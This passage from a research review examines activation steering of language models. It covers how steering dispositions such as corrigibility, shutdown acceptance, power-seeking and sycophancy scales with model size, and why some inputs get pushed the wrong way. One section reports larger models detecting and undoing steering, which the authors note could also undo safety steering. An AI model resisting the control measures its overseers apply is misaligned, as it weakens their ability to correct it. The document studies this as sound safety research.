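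One low component pulls a harmonic mean down sharply, so this score can fall for reasons unrelated to how well steering changes behaviour. For example, if all three components are 0.8, the score is 0.8. If a larger model takes on the behaviour just as well but its repetitive language lowers one component to 0.2, the score falls to 0.4.

The 32B model's success rating was also lower on average. The count of 8 to 2 applies only to the joint score, so it doesn't show how consistent the gap in success was. The success rating also measures how much of the behaviour is present after steering rather than how much steering added, so a small model that hallucinates more before steering would have an advantage.

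The comparison used the same ten steering strengths for both models. If the 32B model needs larger multipliers, as Llama 3 70B did, averaging over that shared range favours the smaller model. But the vector was added at every layer, and OLMo-2 32B has twice as many layers as the smaller model, so it received twice as many additions. It is therefore hard to say which model was steered more strongly overall.

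The 16 combinations are also not fully independent, because CAA and its rescaled version use the same direction and all four methods share the same examples. Deshpande and colleagues limit their conclusion to OLMo-2.

The direction of steering also matters for safety. The experiments steered models to be more sycophantic, but a 32B model that resists this might still respond well to a vector that reduces sycophancy.

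### Dispositions at two sizes in earlier studies

Several studies described earlier steered the same disposition in two models from one family, although they weren't designed to test the effect of model size. The table compares their results, again with approximate logit conversions.

| Disposition | Models | Unit | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | Llama 2 7B and 13B | Logits | +1.7 | +1.3 |
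| Survival instinct (accepting shutdown) | Llama 2 7B and 13B | Logits | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| AI coordination | Llama 2 7B and 13B | Logits | +1.9 | +0.8 |
| Corrigibility | Qwen2.5 7B and 14B | Logits | +1.8 | +0.7 |
| Power-seeking | Qwen2.5 7B and 14B | Logits | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Power-seeking in free text | Qwen2.5 7B and 14B | Points out of 10 | +1.1 | +1.6 |
| Honesty under pressure | Qwen2.5 7B and 14B | Points out of 100 | +6.9 | +6.7 |

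The Llama 2 figures come from Panickssery and colleagues, the next three rows from Li and Kasneci, and the honesty scores from Góral and colleagues, who spread the steering over many layers.

On answer letters, the larger model moved less than the smaller one in four of the five rows and about equally in the other. In free text, it moved more on power-seeking and about equally on honesty. The first six rows all use a multiplier of 1, whereas Góral and colleagues tuned the strength separately for each model. Theirs is the only tuned comparison in the table, and it shows almost no difference between the models, as the fixed-dose explanation predicts.

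These differences are small, and the models differ only about twofold in size, so the pattern is weak. The Llama 2 rows also don't independently support Ali and colleagues, because both papers used the same two models and nearly the same method.

### Plain concepts from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters

Wu and colleagues covered the widest range of model sizes, but they steered concepts such as "Paris" or "piano" rather than dispositions. They tested 24 concepts in 17 models, scaled every vector to the length of the residual stream, and chose the layer and strength on one set of concepts before testing on another. These steps remove the two problems that make the Llama and OLMo comparisons hard to interpret.

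The effect is how much steering raised the log-probability of words for the target concept, such as "Eiffel", compared with words for a matched control concept, such as "Tokyo". An effect of 4.5 means that steering multiplied the odds of the target words over the control words by about 90. These numbers can't be compared with gains on answer letters, where the model had only two options.

| Family | Models up to 14B | Models of 24B and above |
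|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B: 9.4; 1.7B: 17.2; 4B: 6.9; 8B: 13.2; 14B: 13.1 | 32B: 4.9 |
| Llama 3 | 1B: 11.0; 3B: 13.1; 8B: 11.0 | 70B: 4.5 |
| Mistral | 8B: 7.0 | 24B: 5.5 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B: 21.0 | 27B: 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | | 72B: 7.1 |

Wu and colleagues found no detectable trend in the Qwen3 models up to 14B. The effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling in size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73. This interval accounts only for variation among the 24 concepts, so it isn't strong evidence against a decline, even though it nearly excludes one. The effect also varies among the five models, from 6.9 to 17.2, with no clear pattern by size. Treating each model as a single data point gives a rough interval of −4 to 4 per doubling, which allows for a steep rise or a steep fall. "No detectable trend" is therefore accurate, and Wu and colleagues note that it doesn't mean steering is unaffected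 by size.

Steering had clearly positive effects in all five models of 24B and above. In three of the four families with both smaller and larger models, though, the effect was weaker in the larger models, and the drop was large in Qwen3 and Llama. Wu and colleagues don't interpret these drops, because they tested fewer settings in the larger models and could have missed the best one. They tried two layer depths instead of three, and three steering strengths instead of five.

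The coarser grid may not account for the whole drop, because it included the depth that every smaller Qwen3 model had selected, about 80% of the way through the model. Numerical precision doesn't explain the drop, since the 32B model scored 4.9 and 4.3 at two different precisions. A finer search on the larger models would take little compute to test whether the grid is responsible, and its result could change the overall conclusion.

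This study also used very high doses. In the larger models, the added vector was 0.5 to 2 times as long as the residual stream, whereas Raj used a relative dose of 0.20 when testing how steering one behaviour affected others. The positive effects therefore show that the right words became more likely, but not that the models could still write normally.

Dispositions may also respond to steering differently from concepts. In Qwen3 8B, steering had an average effect of 20.4 for objects but only 7.5 for abstract ideas such as freedom. Corrigibility is presumably more like an abstract idea than an object.

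A second study of concepts, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026), used much smaller models. It compared five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia helps isolate the effect of size because its developers trained every model on the same data in the same order and did not turn any of them into chat assistants.

The main finding is that more concepts are "steerable" in larger models. However, Billa's count for Pythia doesn't rest on steering. It uses the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final conversion into word scores to the activations at an earlier layer. A concept counts as steerable if, at some layer, this puts the correct word first on more than 10% of the prompts. Billa also steered the concepts and measured how much the probability of the target word rose:

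| | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts counted as steerable, out of 23 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Average rise in probability, in percentage points | 1.1 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

The count rises until 2.8B and then levels off. The measured effect is much less regular. It more than triples between the two smallest models but is about the same at 6.9B as at 410M. The better-supported conclusion is that very small models are hard to steer, and that size made little difference from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

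Billa's lens scores suggest that the same concepts are easy to steer in models of different sizes. Scores from a 1.5B Qwen model predicted how well each concept could be steered in a 7B Qwen model and an 8B Llama model, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.85. Tan and colleagues found similar agreement between two models in how well dispositions could be steered.

### Other ways of steering

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) report in *Aggregate and conquer* that steering works better on larger models. They steer with recursive feature machines instead of average differences. For each layer, they train a predictor to tell from the activations whether a prompt involves a concept. They then find which changes to the activations would alter the prediction most, retrain the predictor with more weight on those directions, and repeat. They use the strongest direction at the end as that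 layer's steering vector, and add a vector at every layer. Because the predictor can be nonlinear, this method might find concepts that a simple average misses.

UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements* quotes the team as observing that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable". Newer models usually have more and better training data, so they could be easier to steer for reasons other than size.

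Recursive feature machines, one of the four methods that Deshpande and colleagues tried, also don't reliably reverse the OLMo-2 result. The 32B model had the higher average joint score in only 2 of the 16 combinations of method and target, so the 7B model must have scored higher on at least two of the four targets with this method.

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods other than CAA in up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Only one of them, DoLa, relates to a disposition. It is meant to make answers more factual by favouring words whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. The table shows the share of TruthfulQA questions on which the model scored the correct answer highest.

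| | Without DoLa | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.44 | 0.39 |

A model's generation seems to matter more than its size in these results. Steering works in Llama 1 7B and fails in Llama 2 70B, but it also fails in the newer small models. Within a generation, going from about 7 to 70 billion parameters made steering work slightly less well in Llama 2 and Qwen 2 and made no difference in Llama 3.

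The other two methods try to make a model perform a task, such as translating a word, without showing it examples. Function vectors add the average output of selected attention heads, and task vectors replace an activation with one recorded while the model was following examples. Da Silva and colleagues found almost no pattern in where function vectors worked. Task vectors were more dependable in larger models, and worked reasonably well in all seven models with 13B parameters or more. This is mild evidence that a vector placed in the residual stream can work well in a larger model, at least when the vector represents a task.

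### Why might size matter?

Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models "drown out" the steering vector because more computation follows it. They compare this to human thought, in which a single idea has less influence on a longer chain of reasoning, but they did not test this explanation.

Their own results don't fit well with the idea that later layers drown out the vector. Steering worked best about 40% of the way through each model, which leaves roughly 19 layers after the vector in the 7B model, 24 in the 13B and 48 in the 70B. On the fitted curve, the effect more than halves between the 7B and 13B models, a difference of five layers, but stays almost the same between the 13B and 70B models, a difference of 24. The OLMo-2 experiment also counts against this idea. Deshpande and colleagues added the vector again at every layer, which should make it harder to drown out, yet success was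 still lower in the 32B model.

A second possibility is that residual stream activations have a larger norm in larger models, so the same multiplier gives a smaller relative dose. This is the only explanation that researchers have tested across several sizes. Wu and colleagues found that relative doses in Qwen3 varied unevenly with size, which is evidence against a general rule that larger models get smaller doses. But most size comparisons involve only two or three models, and irregular variation can easily produce a gap between so few. Neither Ali and colleagues nor Hao and colleagues report relative doses, though Hao and colleagues propose studying the ratio in future.

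Stronger post-training could also make larger chat models harder to steer. The studies are compatible with this explanation. Ali and colleagues found a decline in chat models, while the Pythia models and the Qwen3 models up to 14B had no post-training and showed no clear decline. But the Pythia and Qwen3 studies also steered plain concepts, so the kind of target might explain the difference instead.

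Results from Llama 2 count against a simple version of the explanation that post-training makes models resist steering. If it did, the behaviour they were trained to show should be the hardest to steer away from. Llama 2 Chat was trained to refuse harmful requests, yet Ali and colleagues found that steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it at all three sizes.

Goel, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *PSA*, added random noise to steering vectors to protect private information in the contrast pairs, and tested the effect on refusal in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The noise did less harm in larger models. They suggest a related explanation, which is that larger chat models already contain enough knowledge about aligned behaviour to depend less on the examples. The disposition might also stand out more clearly from the noise in a larger model, and their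 experiment can't separate these explanations.

The most informative way to test how post-training affects steering would be to steer the same disposition in the base and chat versions of models of several sizes. Da Silva and colleagues compared base and post-trained models with their own methods, and found that post-training improved function vectors on average but made task vectors worse.

Larger size might also help steering, because a larger model could represent a disposition more cleanly, so that a vector contains less of anything else. Hao and colleagues favour this explanation for the greater robustness of Llama 3 70B, and one of their side results supports it. They made some vectors from a single pair of descriptions each, such as maximising control over decisions versus deferring to humans. These worked poorly in the 8B model, but adding them to the 70B model moved its answers in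 the intended direction. The larger model seems to have connected the description of a behaviour more closely with choosing it.

The Pythia results suggest that cleaner representations don't necessarily lead to stronger steering. The average logit lens score in Billa rose from 0.055 in the smallest model to 0.118 in the largest. Most of that increase came after 410M, where the steering effect had stopped growing.

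The last explanation is that larger models detect the effects of steering and correct them. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain ordinary topics while steering them towards something unrelated. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B about probability and steered it towards body positions. It began by discussing standing and sitting, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then gave a mostly relevant explanation, although the steering was still on.

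Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved its answer in this way in 3.8% of replies, compared with less than 1% for Llama 3.1 8B and for Gemma 2 at 2B, 9B and 27B. The comparison is fairer than most because McKenzie and colleagues set the steering strength separately for each model and steering direction, aiming for first attempts that averaged 30 points out of 100. The 70B model's behavior also wasn't specific to the kind of vector they mainly used, as contrastive vectors built from Wikipedia text gave a rate of 3.6%.

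They also looked for a cause inside the model and identified 26 features that responded differently to on-topic and off-topic replies. Switching these off cut the rate of successful correction from 3.8% to 2.8%. Part of the effect comes from the model reading its own off-topic text, since the unsteered model corrected itself 7 to 13.5% of the time when they gave it an off-topic opening.

This is the best-studied form of resistance, but it probably explains little of the decline in other experiments. It affects fewer than one reply in 25. It also takes several sentences to appear, and Ali and colleagues scored a choice between two answers, which leaves the model no time to recover. Sycophancy is probably harder for a model to detect than a digression about body positions in an answer about probability, because a sycophantic reply stays on topic.

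Self-correction could matter more if developers encourage it. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, the rate of successful correction rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. They point out that a model can't distinguish harmful steering from steering meant to make it safer, so self-correction could interfere with both. They also say they can't separate the effect of size from that of architecture or training, because only one of their models self-corrected at a substantial rate.

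### Models above 100 billion parameters

The largest model in these comparisons is Qwen2.5 72B. Most of what is known about steering the leading commercial models comes from the companies that build them. UC San Diego notes that Beaglehole's team could not test closed models such as Claude.

Anthropic has steered its own models but does not publish their sizes. In its best-known demonstration, described by Beaglehole and colleagues, strengthening a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made Claude's replies focus on the bridge. Billa reports that Sofroniew and others at Anthropic found in 2026 that 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 correspond to linear directions that influence its behaviour.

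Adding a direction to the activations therefore still changes what a frontier model does, so steering is unlikely to stop working entirely above some size. But neither demonstration compared models of different sizes, and the directions represented a bridge and an emotion, not a disposition like corrigibility. Outside researchers could compare sizes using the open models that now exceed 100 billion parameters, though this would need far more hardware than the 7B experiments that make up most of the literature.

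## Why does steering push some inputs the wrong way?

A steering vector is an average over many questions, and it can have the opposite of its intended effect on questions that differ from the average. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the model researchers have studied most closely, this happens on about a third of test questions. The share varies greatly between dispositions, and nobody seems to have measured how it changes with model size.

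### The first question-by-question test

Early papers on steering mostly reported average effects. Tan and colleagues were the first to analyse how the effect varies between questions. They used 40 question sets, including the AI risk, sycophancy and TruthfulQA questions from the original CAA study and a random selection of sets about personality and beliefs, such as narcissism, interest in music and support for utilitarianism. They built each vector from 40% of the questions in a set, used another 10% to choose the layer, and tested the vector on the remaining half.

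"Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors" reports steering experiments on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, with steerability calculated separately for each test question. A question is anti-steerable if its steerability is negative.

Every set had some anti-steerable questions, and in several sets they made up almost half, about as many as a random vector would produce.

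The spread of steerability across questions also differed between sets. The neutral corrigibility questions varied a lot but formed a single cluster around a high value, while the myopic reward questions formed two separate clusters. In some of the sets with two clusters, one cluster had negative steerability, so the vector worked on one group of questions and pushed the other the wrong way.

Opposite effects like these cancel out in an average. This might be why the founding study's myopic reward vector barely changed the average letter probability in Llama 2 7B, even though it strongly changed what the model wrote.

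Poor settings don't seem to explain the failures. Tan and colleagues searched again for the best layer, using the sets that steered worst, and almost always found the same one. Changing the range of multipliers also made little difference to which sets steered well.

### Steerability bias

Tan and colleagues then looked for features of a question that predicted how well steering would work. Two simple ones often did: whether the matching answer was (A) or (B) and, in the sets with yes-or-no answers, whether it was "Yes" or "No".

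This was surprising because they had balanced both features when they built the vectors. Steering still tended to work better when the matching answer was "Yes". Neither letter had an advantage overall, but one often did within an individual set. For example, the neutral corrigibility vector worked better when the matching answer was (B), and a vector for a model's awareness of being a language model worked better when it was (A).

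They call this steerability bias. It is a bias in how far steering changes the logits, so it differs from the familiar tendency of language models to prefer one answer letter. If a model usually prefers (A), a researcher can measure that preference before steering and subtract it, but this doesn't remove steerability bias.

Some made-up numbers show how a small bias can make half the questions anti-steerable. Suppose that a vector favours the disposition and also slightly favours the letter A, and that the two effects add:

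| | Weak effect on the disposition | Strong effect on the disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Logits gained from the disposition, per unit of multiplier | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Logits gained by answer (A), per unit of multiplier | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Steerability when (A) is the matching answer | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Steerability when (B) is the matching answer | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| Anti-steerable share | 50% | 0% |

The bias is the same in both columns, but it reverses the effect only where the disposition itself responds weakly to steering. It also splits the questions into two clusters. A bias of this kind would make the two myopic reward clusters correspond to the two letters, though Tan and colleagues don't say that they do.

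Balancing the data doesn't prevent this. Half the pairs contribute "A minus B" and the other half "B minus A", so the letters cancel if the model represents each one the same way whatever answer it stands for. But if a letter's activation also depends on that answer, some of the letter's contribution can remain in the vector. Even if the vector favors neither letter, later layers might respond to it more strongly when one particular letter marks the matching answer.

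The answer letters and the words "Yes" and "No" explained much of the variation between questions in some sets, but most of it remained unexplained in others. Tan and colleagues expect that there are other, undiscovered biases of this kind. These would be harder to spot because few features of a question are as easy to label as its answer letter.

### A third of questions backfire, whatever the prompt format

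Braun and colleagues tested whether better contrast pairs could solve the problem. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 question sets of the same kind, building each vector from 250 contrast pairs and testing it on 500 questions.

They built vectors from seven types of prompt, made by combining three elements: the appended answer letter that CAA normally uses, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples that show or avoid it. The test questions always had the same plain format. The ranges in the table cover the seven prompt types.

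| | Average gain in logits | Anti-steerable share |
|---|---|---|
| Six most steerable sets | 2.12 to 3.15 | 9.5% to 22.5% |
| All 36 sets | Positive for every prompt type | 29% to 43% |
| Six least steerable sets | Negative for some prompt types | About half |

No prompt type was clearly better than the others. The anti-steerable share ranged from 3% to 50% across individual sets, so the choice of disposition matters far more than the choice of prompt. Even among the most steerable dispositions, between one in eleven and one in four questions typically moved the wrong way. This seriously limits steering as a safety tool, because a vector added to make a model more corrigible would also make it less corrigible on some inputs.

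*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that extends this work, compares the prompt types more closely. Sets of questions that steered well with one prompt type usually steered well with the others, with correlations often above 0.8. The correlations were much weaker for individual questions. Vectors built only from worked examples even correlated negatively with many of the others, so they often worked well on questions where those vectors worked badly.

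Which questions backfire depends partly on the steering vector, so there doesn't seem to be a fixed group that a developer could identify once and then leave unsteered. The disposition being steered mainly determines how many questions backfire.

A shortage of data is also an unlikely explanation. In the thesis, Braun built vectors from small random subsets of 500 contrast pairs and compared them with the vector from all 500. With 100 pairs, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 for most sets, and with 150 it was above 0.95. Some similarity is inevitable because the full 500 include each subset, but if the activation differences were pure noise, 100 pairs would give only about 0.45. Most of these vectors therefore have a stable direction, and adding more questions of the same kind would hardly change it.

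### When the pairs disagree

Braun and colleagues explain this geometrically. The average of the activation differences from the contrast pairs represents every question well if those differences all point roughly the same way, but otherwise it can represent some questions badly and point the opposite way for others.

Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers and there were three contrast pairs, with differences of (3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, 0). Their average is

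$$v = \frac{(3,1)+(3,-1)+(-3,0)}{3} = (1, 0)$$

| Difference for the pair | Length | Cosine similarity to the vector |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3.16 | 0.95 |
| (3, −1) | 3.16 | 0.95 |
| (−3, 0) | 3.00 | −1.00 |

On the question with the difference (−3, 0), lowering the first number moves the model towards the matching answer. The vector raises that number, so it pushes the model towards the opposite answer, and a larger multiplier makes that push stronger.

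The example assumes that later layers respond to the vector along the same direction that separates the two answers. This may not be exactly true in a real model, so an opposed pair makes a backfire likely but not certain.

The averaging also explains how a vector can work on average and still fail on a large minority of questions. The dot product of a difference with the vector measures how far the two point the same way, scaled by their lengths. Here the dot products are 3, 3 and −3, with an average of 1. For any CAA vector, this average equals the vector's squared length, so it can't be negative, even if many of the differences point against the vector.

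Opposed pairs also shorten the steering vector. Without the opposed pair, the average would have been (3, 0), which points the same way but is three times as long. Including that one pair out of three therefore reduces the relative dose by two thirds at any given multiplier.

Braun measured this shortening in Llama 2 7B by dividing the average length of the individual differences by the length of the vector. The ratio would be 1 if every difference were identical, and it is about 3.1 in the example. Braun found ratios close to 2 for the most steerable sets and above 4 for the least steerable.

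If the individual differences were equally long in both groups, the vectors for the least steerable sets would be less than half as long as those for the most steerable sets. The individual differences in the least steerable sets were also somewhat shorter, which shortens their vectors further. Some dispositions are therefore less steerable partly because their vectors are shorter and push less strongly, at least in studies that leave the vectors at their original lengths. A larger multiplier can make up for a shorter vector, but not for individual differences that point in different directions.

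Pairs could give different directions because the questions cover more than one behaviour, such as sycophancy towards researchers and sycophancy towards voters. The model might also represent a disposition along a curve, or in a way that depends on context, so that no single direction fits every question. Braun favours this kind of explanation and argues that adding one fixed vector is too rigid a change for some behaviours.

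### Measures that predict steerability

The geometric account suggests that researchers could tell in advance which vectors will work, without steering anything. Braun and colleagues use directional agreement, which is the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the vector:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\Delta_i\cdot v}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

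where Δᵢ is the difference for pair i and n is the number of pairs. In the example above, it is (0.95 + 0.95 − 1.00)/3, or 0.30. Across the 36 sets, higher agreement went with larger effects and fewer anti-steerable questions.

They also measured how well the vector separates activations recorded at matching answers from those recorded at opposite answers. The two groups are completely separate along the vector's direction in the most steerable sets but overlap heavily in the least steerable ones.

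Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this work to six models from three families. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^+)+\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

The numerator is the squared length of the steering vector. The denominator is the sum of the two groups' total activation variances, where Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ are the groups' covariance matrices and the trace (Tr) of each matrix is that group's total variance. For example, if the vector has length 6 and each group has a total variance of 36, the ratio is 36/72, or 0.5.

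The subject matter of a question affects the signal-to-noise ratio but not directional agreement. Two copies of a question about medicine share whatever the model represents about medicine, so subtracting one activation from the other removes that part before directional agreement is calculated. It remains in the signal-to-noise ratio as noise, because questions about medicine and questions about politics produce different activations within each group.

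Bhattarai and Alhanai tested 38 question sets, covering personality, truthfulness and safety, at many layers of each model. Across all the models, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76. The correlation was still 0.74 after they removed the average differences between layers, so it isn't merely due to some layers being easier to steer than others.

They also built artificial activations that mixed a feature whose true direction they knew with many other features. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the CAA vector matched the true direction. It had a much weaker relationship with the number of other features (−0.33) and none with how much the features overlapped. They conclude that the ratio predicts steerability because it shows whether averaging has recovered the right direction.

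This is plausible, but the artificial data contained only one true direction, shared by every example. The test shows that the ratio can detect a direction buried in noise, but it didn't cover dispositions with several directions, which make steering unreliable according to the geometric account.

### Why prediction doesn't prove the cause

Bhattarai and Alhanai caution that their results are correlations and that some other factor could cause both separation and steerability.

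Vector length affects both measured separation and steerability. If one vector is twice as long as another with the same direction, its signal-to-noise ratio is four times as high when the variances are equal. Its steerability is also twice as high, because each unit of multiplier adds twice as much to the activations. Some correlation would therefore appear even if separation didn't matter in itself. On the personality sets, squared vector length alone had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.72 with steerability in the Qwen and Gemma models. In the two Llama models this correlation was close to zero, although the rank correlations were 0.44 and 0.49. Length therefore probably explains only part of the result.

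Sets with similar directional agreement can also differ greatly in the share of questions on which steering backfires. Suppose half the differences in a set are (1, 3) and half are (1, −3), where the second number reflects whether the matching answer is (A) or (B). The average is again (1, 0), and the directional agreement is 0.32, almost the same as in the earlier example, but here the vector opposes none of the pairs.

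Raising directional agreement between the individual differences is not enough to make steering work. The strongest evidence for this comes from comparing prompt types. Braun found that adding instructions or worked examples made the differences agree much more closely. With instructions and no answer letter, ten pairs were enough to give a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the full vector on most sets. Yet these vectors didn't steer more reliably, probably because every pair contained the same two instructions, so part of the agreement reflected the instructions rather than the disposition.

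Braun also trained classifiers to separate the matching activations from the opposite ones, and they succeeded even in sets where steering worked badly. This is only weak evidence that the model represents these dispositions clearly but in a direction that averaging misses, because Braun tested the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations used to train them. With 4,096 numbers per activation, the classifiers would separate even meaningless groups.

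Separation also doesn't show whether later layers use the direction. In Billa's tests of Gemma 2 2B on geography questions, a small trained network could recover the right answer from the activations every time, but the logit lens, which uses only the model's own output step, recovered it for only 28% of prompts. Steering at the middle layer had no effect on concepts like these, although the information was present there.

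Geometry was an even weaker predictor when Raj steered one behaviour and measured another. The cosine similarity between the two behaviours' vectors had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the change in the second behaviour. Ignoring signs reduced the correlation to 0.04, so the angle between two vectors weakly predicted the direction of a side effect and barely predicted its size.

These measures are still useful for screening. They need only the activations that a researcher has already recorded to build the vector, and a low score is a good reason to expect problems with steering. But each measure gives one number for a whole set of questions, so a developer can't use it to identify which inputs steering will push the wrong way.

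### Does a larger model help?

Tan and colleagues argue that steerability depends mostly on the dataset rather than the model. Their main evidence is that steering tended to work well on the same datasets in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, with a rank correlation of 0.77. In an appendix, they add Gemma 2 2B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and report high correlations between every pair of models. The ranking of dispositions from easy to hard to steer therefore seems to hold from 2 to 70 billion parameters.

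Tests on a small model should therefore give a good idea of which dispositions will be difficult to steer in a large one. But the correlation only compares how the sets rank within each model, so it would be exactly the same if steering were half as effective in the 14B model on every set. The four models also come from several families and generations, so even a difference in overall effectiveness couldn't be attributed to size.

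The amount of variation in the effect between questions is less consistent across models. Its correlation between Llama and Qwen was only 0.47, and many sets varied much more in one model than in the other. Since this variation produces anti-steerable examples, the model may matter more for reliability than for the average effect.

Bhattarai and Alhanai come closer to a fair comparison because they tested two model sizes in each of three families. The table shows how each measure correlates with steerability after removing average differences between layers.

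| | Signal-to-noise ratio, smaller model | Signal-to-noise ratio, larger model | Directional agreement, smaller model | Directional agreement, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 4B and 14B | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3, 4B and 12B | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Llama, 3B and 8B | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

The measures predict steerability at both sizes, but slightly less well in the larger model in five of the six comparisons. Billa found the opposite trend for plain concepts in much smaller models, where the correlation between the logit lens score and the steering effect rose from 0.42 at 160 million parameters to 0.86 at 6.9 billion. These trends show how well a researcher can predict which question sets will work, not whether larger models can be steered more reliably. Bhattarai and Alhanai don't report the level of steerability or the anti-steerable share for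 each size.

Two other studies bear on this question but don't answer it. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (Becker, Chu and Lao, 2026) reports "direction accuracy", which appears to be the share of questions that steering moves the intended way. For the paper's baseline method, it was 50% in Llama 3.2 1B, 79% in Llama 3.2 3B and 53% in Llama 3 8B. If the rest of the questions were anti-steerable, their share would be 50%, 21% and 47%, which shows no consistent trend with model size. The paper also doesn't explain what the baseline method is.

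Their method, which chooses a separate multiplier for each prompt, raised direction accuracy over ordinary CAA on all ten question sets they compared, by an average of 25 percentage points. On neutral corrigibility, accuracy rose from about 65% to 78%. Between 22% and 34% of questions still failed, depending on the set. Some failures are expected, because a different positive multiplier changes the size of a push but usually not its direction.

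*Look Before You Steer* (2026) steered Gemma 2 at two sizes, using individual refusal-related features that a separate network had found in the activations. Within the range of multipliers tested, 11% to 27% of the features failed to change refusal enough in the 2B model, compared with 2 of 75 in the 9B model. The failed features did reduce refusal at larger multipliers, so they were weak rather than anti-steerable. The difference between the models may also not be due to size alone, because both were steered at layer 20, which is more than three quarters of the way through the 2B model but only about halfway through the 9B model.

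No study seems to have measured the anti-steerable share of the same dispositions across several sizes of one model family. Filling this gap should take little extra work, because Bhattarai and Alhanai have already steered two sizes in each of three families and measured the logit differences on test questions. Fitting a slope to each question, instead of to the average, would give a first estimate of how the share changes with size between 3 and 14 billion parameters.

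## How much fluency and ability does steering cost?

At moderate strengths, steering usually lowers the scores of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by no more than a few percentage points on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. Scores seem to drop more on arithmetic that the models have to work out in writing. At high strengths, the models' text becomes incoherent. Larger models may tolerate larger multipliers, but it is unclear whether they lose less ability for the same change in behaviour.

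### From too little steering to too much

As the multiplier rises from zero, the target behaviour usually becomes more common and peaks, and then the output turns into repetition and gibberish. Hao and colleagues stopped at multipliers of 10 and −10 because the Llama 3 models wrote gibberish beyond them. They attribute this to activations unlike those the model normally computes.

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, measured this curve on 1.4 million outputs. They steered three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters towards 150 concepts, from using emojis to adopting the persona of a caring peer. GPT-5-nano sorted the outputs into three groups. The examples below come from steering a model towards emojis and asking it what machine learning is.

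| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Understeered | The answer lacks the concept | A plain definition |
| Successful | The answer shows the concept and still addresses the prompt coherently | A definition with a few emojis |
| Oversteered | The answer no longer addresses the prompt coherently | A long string of emojis |

The labels agreed closely with those of human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

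As the steering strength rose, the share of understeered outputs fell steadily and the share of oversteered outputs rose, so the share of successful outputs went up and then down. For vectors made from average differences, as in CAA, 16% to 22% of all outputs were successful, depending on the model. This understates what a careful user would get, because it includes strengths that were far too low or far too high. But the success rate was low even at the best single strength, because different concepts need different strengths. The range of strengths that worked was narrow for some concepts and wide for others. The choice of prompt mattered less than the concept.

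Oversteering can be detected early in an answer. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations at a few of the first six tokens of each answer, and it caught at least 87% of the oversteered outputs. A user could therefore discard most settings that oversteer without generating full answers.

Steering can degrade answers well before it turns them into gibberish. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini score answers from 0 to 4 on the target concept, instruction-following and fluency. In Qwen2.5 7B, stronger steering generally raised the concept score, but past a certain point instruction-following and fluency fell noticeably. The harmonic mean of the three scores therefore peaked at a moderate steering strength.

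They also compared steering with a plain written instruction. The table shows their results for broad personality goals, such as being more autonomous. For steering, they used an average-difference vector and tuned its strength beforehand on separate questions.

| | Concept score, instruction | Concept score, steering | Combined score, instruction | Combined score, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
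| Gemma 2 9B | 2.57 | 3.16 | 2.99 | 3.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.41 | 2.77 | 2.76 | 2.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.07 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 2.58 |

Steered answers expressed the personality more strongly than prompted ones in all three models, by 0.36 to 0.59 points, but led by only 0.02 to 0.12 on the combined score. The lead shrinks partly because expression of the personality is only one of the score's three components. The rest of the drop suggests that the steered answers were less fluent or followed the instruction less well. Prompts that also included three examples matched or beat steering on the combined score in every model.

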